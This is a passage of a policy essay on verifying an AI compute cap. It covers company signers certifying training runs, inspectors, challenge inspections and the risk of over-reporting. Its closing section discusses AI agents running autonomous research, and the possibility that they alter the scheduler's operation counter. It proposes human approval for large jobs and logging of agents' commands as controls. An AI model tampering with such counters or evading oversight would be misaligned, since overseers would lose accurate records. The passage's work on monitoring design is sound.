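In the first test, the run passes 10²⁵ operations in mid-January, so the company must list it in April even though the run has not yet broken the cap. An honest signer could expose the run about six weeks before the breach. The finance chief has an unusually good clue, because at $2 per chip-hour the first 90 days use $86 million worth of computing with no matching customer revenue.

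If every signer lies, inspectors need evidence not written by the company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for collecting raw evidence of how a cluster's chips were used, which inspectors could compare with the logs behind clause 4. Without such a method, inspectors could easily miss a run that all the signers had agreed to mislabel.

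In the second test, a signer who disclosed the government's order under clause 5 would risk arrest for revealing a state secret. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare forbidden research a serious offense even if a superior orders it. The precedent is a 1973 directive from CIA director James Schlesinger telling employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled almost 700 pages, but Schlesinger wanted the information, and a government that had ordered a forbidden run would not want it reported.

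The foreign verifier could ask for a challenge inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. An agreement that used this procedure should take away the accused state's vote.

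The government's response could also help show who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government should normally learn of violations on its territory before a foreign verifier does, so a government that fails to report one may be complicit. Its response would help separate the two tests once the run was known, but would not reveal the run.

If the government instead used its own staff in a military data center, the developer's signers could all truthfully certify that their company had obeyed the cap.

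### Objections

The threat of prison probably wouldn't make it much harder to recruit good chief executives, since public companies have filled their top posts for more than two decades despite the penalties for false accounts. It could deter a cluster engineer, who earns less and has less legal help. Narrow questions and a safe way to correct mistakes should make the job more acceptable.

Over-reporting seems more likely, because signers who fear punishment for missing something will report everything. American banks, which can be penalized for failing to report suspicious transactions, file more than four million reports of them a year. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that heavier fines can make banks' reports less useful, because banks start to report transactions they do not find very suspicious. If engineers flagged 500 unusual jobs a quarter, five inspectors who could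 each check two a day would need 50 working days. The law could limit reported exceptions to jobs that might conceal more than 10²⁴ operations, about a month's work for 1,000 H100s.

Employees might also stop writing down their doubts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that nuclear regulation prevents the "strategic overlooking" of risks, and warns of large gaps in accountability if developers do not document their work thoroughly. Scher proposes that developers keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and give inspectors selected records on request.

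Giving inspectors routine access to meeting notes would probably make people more guarded. Inspectors could instead rely on automatic logs, with penalties for deleting them, and get a court order if they needed the notes. The notes can be essential for proving what a signer knew, as Caspar Weinberger's were, so companies should have to keep them.

To protect trade secrets, the copy sent abroad could give only a range in clause 3, such as "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶", while inspectors checked the exact figure on site. Scher also describes AI systems that could review a developer's code and pass on only findings about compliance. Both sides would first have to trust the reviewing system.

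The most difficult objection is that signers may not understand research that AI agents do. ARI would have developers report how much computing power AI systems use for autonomous research, what share of their output humans examine, and whether supervisors can realistically assess each action given the volume and speed. If supervisors can't, the head of research cannot honestly vouch for the purpose of every job.

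The head of research could still certify the number of operations, because the scheduling software can count them whoever or whatever submitted the job. The developer would have to prevent agents from altering the counter and require human approval for any job above 10²⁴ operations. The developer could also let inspectors record every command an agent sends to the scheduler. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.
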